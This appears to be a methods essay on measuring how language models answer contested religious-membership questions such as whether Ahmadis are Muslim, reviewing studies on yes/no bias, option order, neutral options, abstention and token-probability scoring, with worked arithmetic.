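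*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) provides better evidence that forcing preserves a model's judgments. In six languages, eight recent models judged up to 105 short stories about people's conduct, sometimes answering in a sentence of their own and sometimes with a letter that stood for a stated proposition. Once replies that took no side were excluded, the stories' scores in the two formats had a median correlation of 0.92, so the letters kept most of the pattern in the freer answers.

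However, those stories ranged from harmless acts to plain wrongdoing, and any competent format will separate the two. Membership questions about Ahmadis, Latter-day Saints and Messianic Jews are all contested, so a high correlation across a mix of clear and contested cases is weaker evidence about any one of them.

### Do models lean towards "yes" or "no"?

People who answer surveys tend to agree with whatever the question asserts, a tendency called acquiescence bias. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, expected models to do the same. He asked five models, including GPT-4o, 7,595 questions about legal texts, wording each question five ways. The neutral wording asked the model to choose between two descriptions of a contract clause, such as "Valid" and "Void". Another asked whether the clause was valid. The other three asked whether the model agreed that it was valid,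 whether it disagreed, and "don't you agree" that it is valid.

Contrary to his expectation, switching from the neutral wording to a plain yes/no question in English increased the number of negative answers by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. He concluded that models lean towards the word "no" whether it signals agreement or disagreement. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

Braun's published counts support only part of this conclusion. For the "disagree" wording, he compared the number of "no" answers with the number of negative answers to the neutral question. But a model that answers "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" is affirming that the clause is valid, so he was comparing opposite verdicts. A fairer test is consistency under negation, which the table applies to his English counts. If the model is consistent, the shares of "yes" answers to a question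 and to its negation should add up to about 100%.

| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Sum (from unrounded shares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 59% | 126% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 42% | 78% | 120% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 75% | 53% | 128% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38% | 92% | 130% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 98% |

On this pair of questions, four of the five models answered "yes" too often, perhaps because they misinterpreted the awkward "disagree" question. GPT-4o was close to even. Negative answers did rise compared with the neutral wording, but that wording often offered a choice between a named category and "Other", and a model may be biased towards the named category. Braun's data show that wording changes answers a great deal, but they don't establish in which direction.

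Huang and colleagues provide a cleaner test because they asked about each story using ordinary opposites, such as "Was it wrong?" and "Was it right?". All 48 combinations of model and language leaned towards "no" on plain questions, by 11 percentage points on average, though the size of the lean varied between combinations. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that the direction also varies by model, with some strongly biased towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". Researchers therefore have to measure the lean for their own model, language and question rather than use a correction from another study.

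Negative questions, such as "Aren't Ahmadis Muslim?", cause a separate problem because "yes" doesn't mean the same thing in every language. In Japanese, "yes" to a neutral negative question confirms the negative. Huang and colleagues had models begin with "yes" or "no" and finish the sentence, then compared the opening word with the rest. Under a fixed rule for reading the opening word, the two disagreed in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones, so a parser that reads only the first word would get the verdict wrong in nearly a third of the negative cases. The study's six languages didn't include Urdu or Indonesian, in which people are likely to ask about Ahmadis, so the error rate in those languages is unknown.

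### Correcting for the lean

A researcher can estimate the lean by asking the question in two opposite wordings. Let p₁ be the share of replies that place Ahmadis inside Islam when the question is "Are Ahmadis Muslim?", and p₂ the share that do so when it is "Are Ahmadis non-Muslims?". Huang and colleagues use these two formulas:

balanced estimate = (p₁ + p₂) / 2

lean towards "yes" = (p₁ − p₂) / 2

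Suppose, with invented numbers and no refusals, that a model answers "Yes" to the first question 40% of the time and "Yes" to the second 20% of the time. Answering "No" to the second question places Ahmadis inside Islam, so p₁ is 40% and p₂ is 80%. The balanced estimate is 60%, and the lean is minus 20 points, towards the word "No". Someone who asked only the first question would report that the model usually excludes Ahmadis, although the balanced estimate is that it usually includes them.

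The calculation assumes that the lean is constant, lowering inclusion by 20 points in the first wording and raising it by 20 in the second. This can't always be true, because a model with a balanced estimate of 95% and the same lean would have to include Ahmadis 115% of the time in the second wording.

Huang (2026), who also led the study of stories, avoids this in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* by using a logistic curve. In a simple version, the lean shifts the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), by a constant amount. The log-odds of 40% and 80% are about −0.41 and 1.39, and their average, 0.49, converts back to 62%. The two methods nearly agree here but differ more near 0% and 100%. For shares of 50% and 99%, also invented, the constant-lean estimate is 74.5% and the logistic one is 91%. Two percentages aren't enough to tell which assumption is right, so a careful researcher publishes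 both percentages alongside any corrected figure.

Both methods also assume that the two questions are exact opposites. "Non-Muslim" is the term in Pakistan's constitution, so the second question may suggest a legal sense that the first doesn't. Part of the gap between 40% and 80% would then come from a change of meaning, and the average would mix answers to two different questions. A third wording, such as "Do Ahmadis fall outside Islam?", would help test this.

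### The word, its position and the verdict

When a model answers "No" to a prompt that ends with "Yes or No", it gives the verdict that the person doesn't belong to the religion, writes a particular word and picks the second option. Any of these could explain the answer. Huang tried to separate these explanations using 20 moral dilemmas, ten models and 1.35 million trials. He reversed the questions and the order of the options independently. In other trials, he replaced "Yes" and "No" with neutral labels, such as A and B, and varied which label stood for which verdict.

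Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning switched off, had the largest apparent bias. When "Yes" came first, its bias against "Yes" was 0.91 on a scale where 1 is the strongest possible. The word accounted for 0.70 of this and its position for 0.21. With neutral labels, the model had no clear tendency to affirm or deny. If such a model is forced to answer whether Ahmadis are Muslims, a "No" might therefore come entirely from the wording and order of the options.

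GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, had the reverse problem. Its yes/no answers looked almost unbiased, but with neutral labels it had a pull of 0.42 towards whichever answer affirmed the question. Such a model could seem unbiased when answering "Yes" or "No" but affirm both that Ahmadis are Muslims and that they are non-Muslims when answering by letter. Averaging answers to opposite wordings reduces the effect of this bias on the estimate, but the usual yes/no check wouldn't have revealed it.

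The standard remedy for position effects is to print the options in both orders and average the results. Won and colleagues explain how averaging can hide these effects. If a model always picks the second option, it will answer "No" every time when asked about Ahmadis with "Yes or No", and "Yes" every time with "No or Yes". The average is 50%, the same as for an evenly divided model.

On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 chose B in all 20 replies with the options in one order, and in all 20 with the order reversed. They call this position lock, and they count a dilemma as locked if the most common letter is the same in both orders. DeepSeek-V4-Flash locked on all 18 dilemmas, Opus on 11, Claude Sonnet 5 on nine and GPT-5.5 on none. An evenly divided model would lock on about six by chance, so Sonnet's nine could be chance. DeepSeek's 18 clearly aren't, and Opus's 11 probably aren't either.

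The dilemmas were in Korean and allowed only a letter as an answer, which may have made position lock worse. A later model, Claude Opus 5, showed position lock on at most one of the 18 dilemmas in English, however much reasoning effort the researchers requested. Each model therefore needs its own check for position lock, which only requires publishing the results for the two orders separately.

### The same model through another interface

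Won and colleagues first tested the Claude models through Anthropic's command-line program, which ordinary subscribers can use. They then repeated the test through the raw programming interface, which sends the model little beyond the researcher's own prompt. For Opus 4.8, the number of locked dilemmas fell from 11 to 7, and to 4 when they also enabled reasoning. The model's majority choice differed between the program and the raw interface on 4 of the 18 dilemmas.

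Opus also began to refuse the forced choice when questioned through the raw interface, doing so in 74 of 720 replies (10.3%). The reasons given were that one letter would distort a judgment that depended on the situation, or that Opus was not entitled to decide. It never refused through the command-line program, so a researcher who used only that program would have concluded that Opus was willing to choose.

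To look for the cause, the researchers added a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the user's message, like those developers write for software agents. Refusals through the raw interface fell from 85 of 720 to none, and the model's choices also shifted. So instructions that a user never sees can make the model willing to answer. But the added prompt can't be the whole explanation, because it did not reproduce the choices Opus had made through the command-line program. That program has its own system prompt, which the researchers didn't have.

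This is a serious problem for the premise that a forced-choice format does not affect the model's disposition. Two researchers could send identical questions about Ahmadis to the same version of Opus, one through a subscriber's program and one through the raw interface, and publish different answers. Even if both reported their prompts accurately, readers could not tell why the answers differed unless the researchers also reported the interface, the reasoning setting and any system prompt.

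### Four correct answers and one letter

The closest test on a religious subject is the part of IslamicMMLU on Islamic law. Sunni Islam has four main schools of law, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, which recognise one another as valid but may rule differently on the same question. Abdelaal and colleagues produced 800 questions in Arabic, each with four options, one from each school, and hid the schools' names. They told each of 26 models to select "the correct answer" and reply with the letter only, then counted how often it chose each school. A model with no overall preference should choose each about 25% of the time.

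Gemini 3 Flash split its choices almost evenly. GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali ruling 35.6% of the time, and models built for Arabic chose the Hanafi ruling 32% to 33% of the time. The researchers compared each distribution with an even split using a chi-squared statistic, which squares the gap between each observed and expected count, divides it by the expected count and sums the results. They report that, after correcting for the 26 tests, only Claude Opus 4.5 differed significantly from an even split, with a value of 16.06.

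The reported figures are inconsistent. GPT-5.1 chose one school in 35.6% of 800 answers, or about 285, where an even split predicts 200. That school adds 85² / 200, or about 36, to the test statistic. The other three add at least 12 more, the minimum if they split the remaining 515 answers equally, so the total must be at least about 48. By the same arithmetic, a model that chose one school 32% of the time would score at least 21. Both values are well above 16.06, so both results should have stayed significant. Invalid replies could explain the discrepancy, but GPT-5.1's result would miss the threshold only if it gave fewer than about 250 valid answers. Without the counts, the claim that only one model has a significant preference deserves little weight.

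Even if the statistic were sound, the choices might not reveal a default. The researchers shuffled the options, so a bias toward one letter can't easily produce a preference for one school. The content of the options is a bigger concern. In a published example, a previously married woman wants to marry without a guardian. The Hanafi option calls the marriage valid, while the other three call it invalid or void in slightly different words. A model inclined to answer "invalid" has to choose among three near-equivalents, and the count then records its choice as a preference for a particular school.

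An even split among the schools is also hard to interpret. Because the options were shuffled, a model that always chose B would pick each school about a quarter of the time. A model with a firm answer to every question would do the same if its answers were spread evenly across the schools. Gemini 3 Flash got 89% of the ordinary questions on Islamic law right, so it was clearly reading the options there, but it could still choose by position when all four options are correct.

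At most, then, the choices show which ruling a model selects when it is told that exactly one is correct and is not allowed to name a school. This could matter to a user of the Maliki school who receives a Hanbali ruling without knowing it. The choices would be better evidence of a stable default if the model also gave the same ruling when someone asked about the marriage without listing any options.

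The result carries over to membership questions only in part. The four schools accept one another's rulings as legitimate, so a model can pick any of them and give an answer that all four allow. Ahmadis and their critics don't accept each other's answers about who is a Muslim as legitimate, so a one-letter reply has to take a side. The phrase "the correct answer" would also do more harm in membership questions because it implies that the dispute has a settled answer. Whether the model already assumes this is part of what a researcher studying its verdict would want to find out.

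## Neutral options, reports of disagreement and refusals

If a prompt lists "Disputed" as a third answer, or lists no answers at all, a model can reply to "Are Ahmadis Muslim?" without giving a verdict. It can do this in several ways, and some of these replies tell us more than a forced "Yes" would. Researchers therefore lose information if they count all such replies as refusals and study only the rest.

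### Five replies without a verdict

| Kind of reply | Invented example | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I'm not able to take a position on that." | The model declines |
| "I don't know" | "I don't know enough about this movement to say." | The model claims ignorance |
| Report of disagreement | "Ahmadis say they are. Pakistan's constitution says they aren't, and so do many other Muslims." | Who affirms the membership and who denies it |
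| Conditional answer | "By self-identification, yes." | The answer in one sense of "Muslim" |
| Evasion | "The Ahmadiyya movement began in British India in 1889." | Something the user didn't ask |

The conditional answer is the hardest to classify because it gives a verdict, but on a narrower question. A loose parser would record "By self-identification, yes" as a "Yes", so a tally should include the sense of belonging used in each answer. Evasions are also hard to classify. A long history of the movement that mentions the 1974 amendment in passing could be an evasion or a clumsy report of disagreement, and a person and a judge model may well classify it differently.

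A single refusal rate doesn't distinguish refusals from reports of disagreement if it counts every reply without a verdict. In an invented example, two models each give no verdict on whether Ahmadis are Muslims in 60 of 100 replies. In those 60 replies, the first model refuses to answer and the second reports the disagreement. Both have a refusal rate of 60%, although a user learns nothing about Ahmadis from the first model's refusals and a fair amount from the second model's reports. Retraining the first model to behave like the second wouldn't change the rate.

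Another reason to count reports of disagreement separately is that treating them as missing data implies there was a verdict we failed to collect. That fits many of the Muslims in Thailand who gave Pew no verdict, since they had probably never thought about Ahmadis. It doesn't fit a historian who has read both sides for thirty years and ticks "Disputed" because she thinks it is the most accurate answer on the list. A model's report of disagreement may likewise be its considered answer, with no other verdict to collect.

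Reporting disagreement may also be a habit left by training that rewards balance on religious subjects. Asking about other groups can help test this, because a considered report should depend on how much people actually disagree. The test is complicated by the fact that somebody denies the membership of almost every group. A model that reports a dispute over Ahmadis but answers a plain "Yes" for Shias, whom about half of the Muslims Pew polled in Egypt and Morocco do not accept as Muslims, is reporting some disputes and omitting others. Not everyone will accept a report of disagreement as neutral, either. An Ahmadi could fairly object that it treats his membership as an open question when his critics have no standing to raise it.

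### Does neutrality hide a preference?

Two studies from 2026 give conflicting advice on neutral replies. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) conclude that forced choices hide indecision. They tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and justice, which an earlier team had taken from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither the values nor the questions concerned religion.

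They ranked each model's values in two ways. For the stated ranking, they asked the model which of two values should take priority when the two conflict. For the ranking by behaviour, they gave the model dilemmas, such as one faced by an AI system monitoring a clinical trial, and had it choose between two actions. Each choice counted as a win for the values served by the chosen action and a loss for those served by the other.

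The researchers ran a forced version with two answers and an expanded version that added "equal" and "it depends / I cannot decide". When the extra answers were available, neutral replies made up between 48.2% and 100% of the stated comparisons, depending on the model. They then compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a value's places in the two rankings and n is the number of values, here 16. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones about 0 and exactly reversed ones −1.

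| Protocol | Stated comparisons | Dilemmas | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced–forced | Two answers | Two answers | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Expanded–forced | Neutral answers allowed | Two answers | Much higher; about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Expanded–expanded | Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

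For Llama, the rise from 0.2 to 0.7 means that a value's positions in the two rankings typically differed by three or four places instead of nearly six. Mahajan and colleagues left neutral replies out of the rankings, so the improvement came from using only the comparisons in which the model chose a value when it could have replied neutrally. These choices predicted its behaviour in the dilemmas far better than forced ones did. If the same holds for membership questions, a "Yes" from a model that could have answered "Disputed" is considerably better evidence of a latent verdict than a "Yes" from a model without that option.

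The sharp drop in correlation under the expanded–expanded protocol deserves less weight because many models gave so many neutral replies to the dilemmas that few wins and losses remained. A ranking based on so few choices is mostly noise, so the low correlations don't show that these models had no priorities.

Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, warn against the opposite mistake of taking frequent abstention as a sign of fairness, which they say gives researchers a "deceptive sense of safety". They studied social bias in 19 models, with most of the analysis on ten, and concluded that a model can choose a neutral option often and still have a strong preference.

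#### Isolated and comparative questions

The main experiment compares two question formats. An isolated question concerns one person or group, for example "Should the school hire Mary?", and the possible answers are "Yes" and "No". A comparative question presents two candidates, as in "Who should be hired? A: Mary, B: James". Neither prompt contains information that would justify preferring one candidate.

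The researchers collected 25 replies to each prompt and, in the comparative design, presented the options in both orders. They then calculated a measure they call the parity gap. In the comparative design, the gap is the share of choices for one side minus the share for the other, so 0 is an even split and 1 means the model always chose the same side. In the isolated design, they divided each side's rate of "Yes" by the sum of the two rates before subtracting, so that a general tendency to answer "Yes" would not look like a preference for one side.

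On religion, models often showed a preference in comparisons that they had barely shown in isolated questions. BBQ tests which of two people a model picks as fitting a description when the text doesn't identify the right one. The ten models' gaps on BBQ were at most 0.09 in isolation and between 0.18 and 0.35 in comparison. At a gap of 0.35, a model gave the stereotypical answer about 68% of the time.

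Another test, DiscrimEvalGen, asks who should receive a benefit, such as a kidney transplant. Llama-3.1-70B showed practically no gap between Muslims and Christians when it assessed them separately. When it had to choose between them, it chose the Muslim about nine times in ten, a gap of 0.80. These prompts told the models to think step by step, and without that instruction Llama's gap fell to 0.21. Only four of the ten models had a significantly larger gap when choosing between people than when assessing them separately.

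"Are Ahmadis Muslim?" is an isolated question. A comparative version might be "Which of these groups is Muslim? A: Sunnis, B: Ahmadis". A model that counts both groups as Muslim would still have to pick one, and would probably pick Sunnis because they are the more typical example. The gap could then be close to 1 even though the model counts Ahmadis as Muslim. Two groups can both belong to a religion, whereas only one patient can receive the kidney, so for membership it is better to ask about each group separately and compare the answers.

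#### What the neutral option changed

Marcuzzi and colleagues tested a neutral option only for gender, so we cannot learn its effect from their results for religion. They added "C: Prefer not to answer" to the comparative questions, removed the replies in which the model chose it and recalculated the gap. They report that the gap rarely changed by more than five percentage points, and infer that when models pick one of the other options, they choose much as they would under forced choice.

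Their own figures don't support "rarely". In their main results, the gap changed by at least five points in 23 of the 50 combinations of model and test. Fifteen of the 23 were on BBQ and DiscrimEvalGen, where models used the neutral option most. On StereoSet, where models pick the odder of two sentences, no model chose the neutral option in more than 20% of replies, and only one gap changed by five points or more. We can learn little from that stability, because leaving out a few replies can hardly change the gap.

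The scoring can also make a model look less biased simply because it declines to answer. If all 25 replies to a prompt were neutral, Marcuzzi and colleagues recorded an even split, which pulls the average gap towards zero. On BBQ, the gap for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B fell from 24% to 8% once it could decline, which it did 99.5% of the time. At 25 replies per prompt, at most about one prompt in eight can have drawn any committed answer, and the rest counted as zero. For the average to reach 8%, the gap on the prompts with committed answers must have been roughly 60% or more, so the few choices the model still made were more lopsided than before.

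The same calculation suggests the same conclusion for one other DeepSeek model, but it is too imprecise to support a conclusion about the remaining eight. These two cases fit what Mahajan and colleagues found. In both studies, the neutral option seems to have filtered out weak preferences and left strong ones.

So the two conclusions are largely compatible. A model can decline 98 times in 100 and choose the same side in the other two. Forcing it to answer would then hide how rarely it takes a side, while its high rate of neutral replies would obscure which side it favours when it does choose. The studies still differ on what the neutral replies mean. Mahajan and colleagues read them as indecision, while Marcuzzi and colleagues suspect that they hide a preference. Neither study can settle this, because a model may take a side only on the prompts where its preference is strongest and have no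 preference on the others.

The work of Mahajan and colleagues is more relevant to membership questions, because "it depends" is a sensible reply both when two values conflict in the abstract and when "Muslim" has several senses. In the bias tests, any consistent choice is a fault because nothing in the prompt could justify it, but a consistent verdict on Ahmadis might come from a consistent definition. Marcuzzi and colleagues also found that the difference between their two designs nearly disappeared when the text contained enough information to answer. Asking about Ahmadis "under Pakistan's constitution" supplies that kind of information, which is another reason to expect the bare question to be more sensitive to format.

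However, this carries over imperfectly from values to religious groups. Mahajan and colleagues could compare rankings of 16 values, but a single question about Ahmadis gives nothing to rank. A researcher would need a list of groups, perhaps including Latter-day Saints and Messianic Jews, to check whether volunteered verdicts also predict behaviour towards religious groups.

Some models choose an option but write that the choice is arbitrary, and these replies should not be counted as neutral. Marcuzzi and colleagues told models to answer at random and measured the gap again. On RedditBias, a test built from stereotypes found on Reddit, the gap for gender barely changed in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, going from 82% to 77%, but fell from 77% to 9% in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. If a model writes "I'll pick Yes, but only at random", we have to repeat the question with the options swapped before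 believing it.

### A third option can create abstentions

A model may answer "Unknown" because that option is listed, even when the answer looks like honest uncertainty. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models, including GPT-5.4-nano, logic problems that asked whether a conclusion was true or false. Every problem had a correct answer. When the researchers added "Unknown" to the list, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points.

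Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word, such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean", changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. One model wrote that it would "go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty". A model that is avoiding an answer may pick whichever alternative the list provides, so a choice of "Disputed" rather than "Prefer not to answer" may not mean much.

Ling and colleagues argue that the models could often have answered the problems they abstained on. When the researchers removed the extra option and asked again, about 66% of the answers were correct, where guessing would give 50%. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the 66% includes lucky guesses. If a model knows the answer to a share k of these problems and guesses evenly on the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, so 66% implies that k is 0.32. On this simple assumption, the models could solve about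 a third of the problems they abstained on, and abstaining on the other two thirds may have been reasonable.

The models chose "Unknown" far more often on problems where it was the right answer, and two thirds of the mistaken abstentions recurred in all three repeat runs, so the abstentions weren't random. Among Google's open Gemma 4 models, the smaller instruction-tuned versions abstained more than their base models, but this difference mostly disappeared at larger sizes. The extra option had little effect on questions that already had four answers.

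A membership question with the options "Yes", "No" and "Disputed" has the same form as the true-or-false problems, so the effect could well carry over. It would mean something different here, though, because "Disputed" accurately describes the Ahmadi case, while "Unknown" was a wrong answer to the logic problems. A high rate of "Disputed" answers would not be an error, but it might result more from the presence of a third option than from anything the model knows about Ahmadis.

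Two easy controls would help. The first is to replace "Disputed" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean". If the model picks that word about as often as it picked "Disputed", then its choice of "Disputed" is little evidence about the dispute. The second is to keep "Disputed" and ask whether Sunnis are Muslim, which would show how often the model picks that option when hardly anyone disagrees.

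### "I don't know" in Arabic and English

The language of the question can matter even more than the list of answers. For *Sacred or Synthetic?*, Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025) built FiqhQA, a set of 120 questions on Islamic law, covering subjects such as prayer, fasting and marriage. Each question is in Arabic and English and has an answer for each of the four main Sunni schools. To test abstention, they used a tenth of the set, or 48 combinations of question and school in each language. They told the models to say "I don't know" if they had the slightest doubt, and threatened them with jail if they failed to do so.

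Gemini 2.0 Flash abstained on 90% of the Arabic questions and 20% of the English ones. GPT-4o never abstained in English, while Fanar, a model built for Arabic and English, abstained on 25% of the English questions. A stricter prompt, which said that mistakes would also send the user to prison, raised GPT-4o's abstention rate in Arabic to only 38%, while Fanar abstained on 84% of the Arabic questions. Under that prompt, Fanar's rate in English fell from 25% to 4%, although the prompt was presumably meant to raise it.

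Differences in knowledge probably explain only part of this. On the full set, with no invitation to abstain, judges rated 16% of Gemini's English answers and 23% of its Arabic answers as completely wrong. That 7-point gap is much smaller than the one between 20% and 90%. Something about the Arabic prompts themselves also seems to have made "I don't know" more likely.

These results cover 2025 models on a small sample, and developers have since replaced all the commercial models, so the percentages are no guide to current systems. Unlike membership questions, each question had a recorded ruling for the school named in the prompt, so "I don't know" was an admission of ignorance. Atif and colleagues counted only that answer as abstention, so a model that explained a disagreement at length would not have counted as abstaining. The results still show the need to ask about Ahmadis in Urdu, Arabic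 and Indonesian as well as English before describing a model as willing or unwilling to answer.

### How much the missing verdicts could change

The inclusion rate can change depending on whether it counts replies that decline to answer. In an invented example, a model replies 100 times to "Are Ahmadis Muslim?" with a neutral option available. It declines 70 times, says "Yes" 24 times and "No" six times. The inclusion rate is 80% among the 30 "Yes" or "No" answers, but 24% among all 100 replies.

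Now imagine that the model had to choose every time, and that its 30 committed answers stayed the same. If all 70 of the other replies became "No", inclusion would be 24%. If all 70 became "Yes", it would be 94%. In general, with N replies,

lowest possible inclusion = yes / N

highest possible inclusion = (yes + declined) / N.

The gap between the two bounds equals the share of replies in which the model declined to answer, here 70 points. The 80% figure is correct for forced answers only if those replies would also have split four to one in favor of "Yes". If they had split evenly, inclusion would be 59%. For "Yes" to win a majority, at least 27 of the 70 would have had to become "Yes".

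Whether the bounds are a fair summary depends on what the 70 replies contain. Suppose that 40 are reports of disagreement, ten are conditional answers and 20 are refusals, evasions or claims of ignorance. If we accept the reports and conditional answers as answers, only 20 replies have an unknown answer. The plain "Yes" share then lies between 24% and 44% and the plain "No" share between 6% and 26%, with 40% to 60% of replies reporting disagreement and 10% to 30% conditional. These ranges are much narrower than the first one because we no longer treat reports of disagreement and conditional answers as possible plain "Yes" or "No" answers.

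Researchers can follow up each declined reply with "If you had to choose, yes or no?". This may narrow the bounds, but the new answers have all the weaknesses of forced choices. The model may also still refuse some of the questions, as Claude Opus 4.8 did for about one forced choice in ten when Won and colleagues questioned it through the raw interface. It is also doubtful that the original 30 answers would stay the same, because adding or removing an option can change the replies of a model that had been willing to give a definite answer.

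### Declining for Ahmadis and answering for Sunnis

A difference between groups in how often the model declines to answer is a result in itself, although researchers usually treat declined replies as an obstacle to finding the verdict. Suppose instead that all 30 committed answers about Ahmadis in the invented example are "Yes", and that the model answers "Yes" 98 times and declines twice when the question is about Sunnis. Among committed answers, inclusion is 100% for both groups. A paper that reported only this figure would show no difference, although the model affirms Sunnis' membership nearly every time and Ahmadis' less than a third of the time.

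The difference matters to users whatever the model's underlying verdict. A pupil who asks about both groups gets a plain "Yes" for Sunnis and usually no verdict for Ahmadis. She may conclude that it is doubtful whether Ahmadis are Muslims, even though neither answer states this. The difference isn't necessarily unfair to Ahmadis, because far more people dispute their membership than that of Sunnis, and an answer that concealed this would also mislead her.

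The kinds of reply can help show where the difference comes from. If the 70 replies about Ahmadis are mostly accurate reports of disagreement, the model's knowledge of the dispute is enough to explain the difference. If they are mostly refusals, the model more likely learned a rule in training that the group's name triggers. Replies of "I don't know" would suggest that the model has seen too little text about the group. Asking about Shias would help separate some of these explanations. A model that also reports the dispute over Shias is probably responding to disagreement in general. If it answers "Yes" for Shias and refuses for Ahmadis, it may still be responding to how widespread each dispute is, but in that case it must be able to describe the Ahmadi dispute when asked.

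## Probabilities of the answer words

Reading the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" avoids one problem with refusals, because even a model that would decline to answer gives both words some probability. But it also gives some probability to every other word in its vocabulary, and a score based on only two words can hide how much probability the others receive.

### From raw scores to a share

The formula that turns a model's raw scores z into next-token probabilities is called the softmax. At a temperature of 1, it becomes

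P(Yes) = exp(z(Yes)) / Σ exp(z(v)),

and the formula for "No" has the same form. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, as it does in *JET* (2026), a method for scoring candidate answers, and not just over the two words of interest.

Suppose a model reads the question about Ahmadis and gives "Yes" a score of 2.0 and "No" a score of 0.9 (these numbers are invented). The exponentials of these scores are about 7.39 and 2.46. If the exponentials of all the other tokens add up to 236.5, the total is about 246.4. "Yes" then has a probability of about 0.03, "No" has about 0.01, and all the other tokens together have about 0.96.

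Researchers can reduce the pair to one number in two ways:

share = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)) = 0.03 / 0.04 = 75%

log-odds = ln(P(Yes) / P(No)) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

Log-odds of 0 mean that the two words are equally likely, and positive values mean that "Yes" is more likely. The log-odds also equal z(Yes) − z(No), here 2.0 − 0.9, because the sum over the vocabulary cancels out. As a result, they give no information about the other words. A model that gave "Yes" a probability of 0.75 and "No" 0.25 would have the same share and log-odds as the first model, but it would always open with one of the two words, while the first model does so about 4% of the time. Anyone who publishes the 75% share should also report the 96% probability that the first model opens with another word.

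That 96% might belong to openings such as "The", "This" or "Ahmadis", and the replies could go on to affirm the membership, deny it, report the disagreement or refuse to answer. The 4% is also ambiguous. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways in which a first token can mislead. The model may open with something other than a listed answer, as in "I believe the answer is A", or with a word that matches a listed answer but isn't meant as one. For example, "No" could begin "No single authority decides who is a Muslim", and "Yes" could begin "Yes and no".

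*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a simple test for whether other wordings of the answers could change which one leads. They cannot if the probability outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two answers. In the invented example, the outside probability is 0.96 and the gap is 0.02, so the answer with the 75% share could easily fall behind once other wordings are counted. If "Yes" had 0.6 and "No" had 0.3, the outside probability would be 0.1 and the gap 0.3, so "Yes" would stay ahead even if every other opening led to a denial.

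### Spellings, languages and longer answers

A model's vocabulary usually contains several tokens for one answer, such as "Yes", "yes" and "Yes" with a space in front. *Counting on Thinking* (2026), a study of how models weigh evidence, added up the probabilities of all accepted spellings of each answer before comparing the answers. Skipping this step can change the result. If lower-case "no" had a further probability of 0.02 in the invented example, the total for "No" would be 0.03, and the share of "Yes" would fall from 75% to 50%.

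In other languages, researchers need to do more than translate "yes" and "no". Indonesian has two common words for "no", *tidak* and *bukan*, and *bukan* is the usual one for denying that someone is a Muslim. A researcher who counted only *tidak* could miss most denials. In polite Urdu, "yes" is *jī hā̃* and "no" is *jī nahī̃*, so both answers begin with the same word.

The Urdu case calls for scoring the whole answer. By the chain rule, its probability is

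P(answer) = P(first token) × P(second token, given the first) × …

Longer answers tend to score lower because each new token multiplies the score by a number below 1. If every token had a probability of 0.5, a three-token answer would score 0.125 and a four-token answer 0.0625. "They are not Muslims" has one more word than "They are Muslims", so the denial is at a disadvantage. A common remedy is to average the logarithms of the token probabilities, which would give both answers the same score if every token had a probability of 0.5. However, averaging can favor long answers too much, because easily predicted words raise the average.

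A short answer can also be the start of a longer one, so *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) includes the end of the reply in the score. For a membership question, this would avoid counting the probability of "Yes, although many Muslims disagree" toward the one-word answer "Yes".

### Competition between wordings

A deeper problem is that a model spreads its probability over every way of expressing an idea, while the researcher looks up only one. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The correct option is "whirlpool bath", but a model may give much of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't on the list. "Puddle" can then get a higher probability than "whirlpool bath", even though "bathtub" expresses the same idea as the correct option.

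Even common answer words such as "Yes" and "No" can mislead, because a model may use other wordings more often for one verdict than for the other. In the example, suppose that 0.05 of the 0.96 belongs to replies that begin "Ahmadis are not Muslims", and that none of it belongs to affirmations. Denials then total 0.06 and affirmations 0.03, so the model denies membership twice as often as it affirms it, but "Yes" still has 75% of the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". This error would be especially likely with a model that affirms briefly and denies at length.

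Holtzman and colleagues correct for competition by dividing an answer's probability after the full question by its probability after a short, neutral text, which in one of their tests is only the word "because". The result measures how much more likely the question makes the answer. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) had proposed a related correction, which adjusts the scores until all answers score equally on a "content-free" input, such as "N/A" in place of the question. With no worked examples in the prompt, this earlier correction raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy at sorting news articles by topic from 43.9% to 73.9%.

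Applied to the invented example, a simple version of the correction works like this. Suppose a content-free question gives "Yes" a share of 60%. We divide each share by its baseline and rescale:

"Yes": 0.75 / 0.60 = 1.25

"No": 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625

corrected share = 1.25 / (1.25 + 0.625) ≈ 67%.

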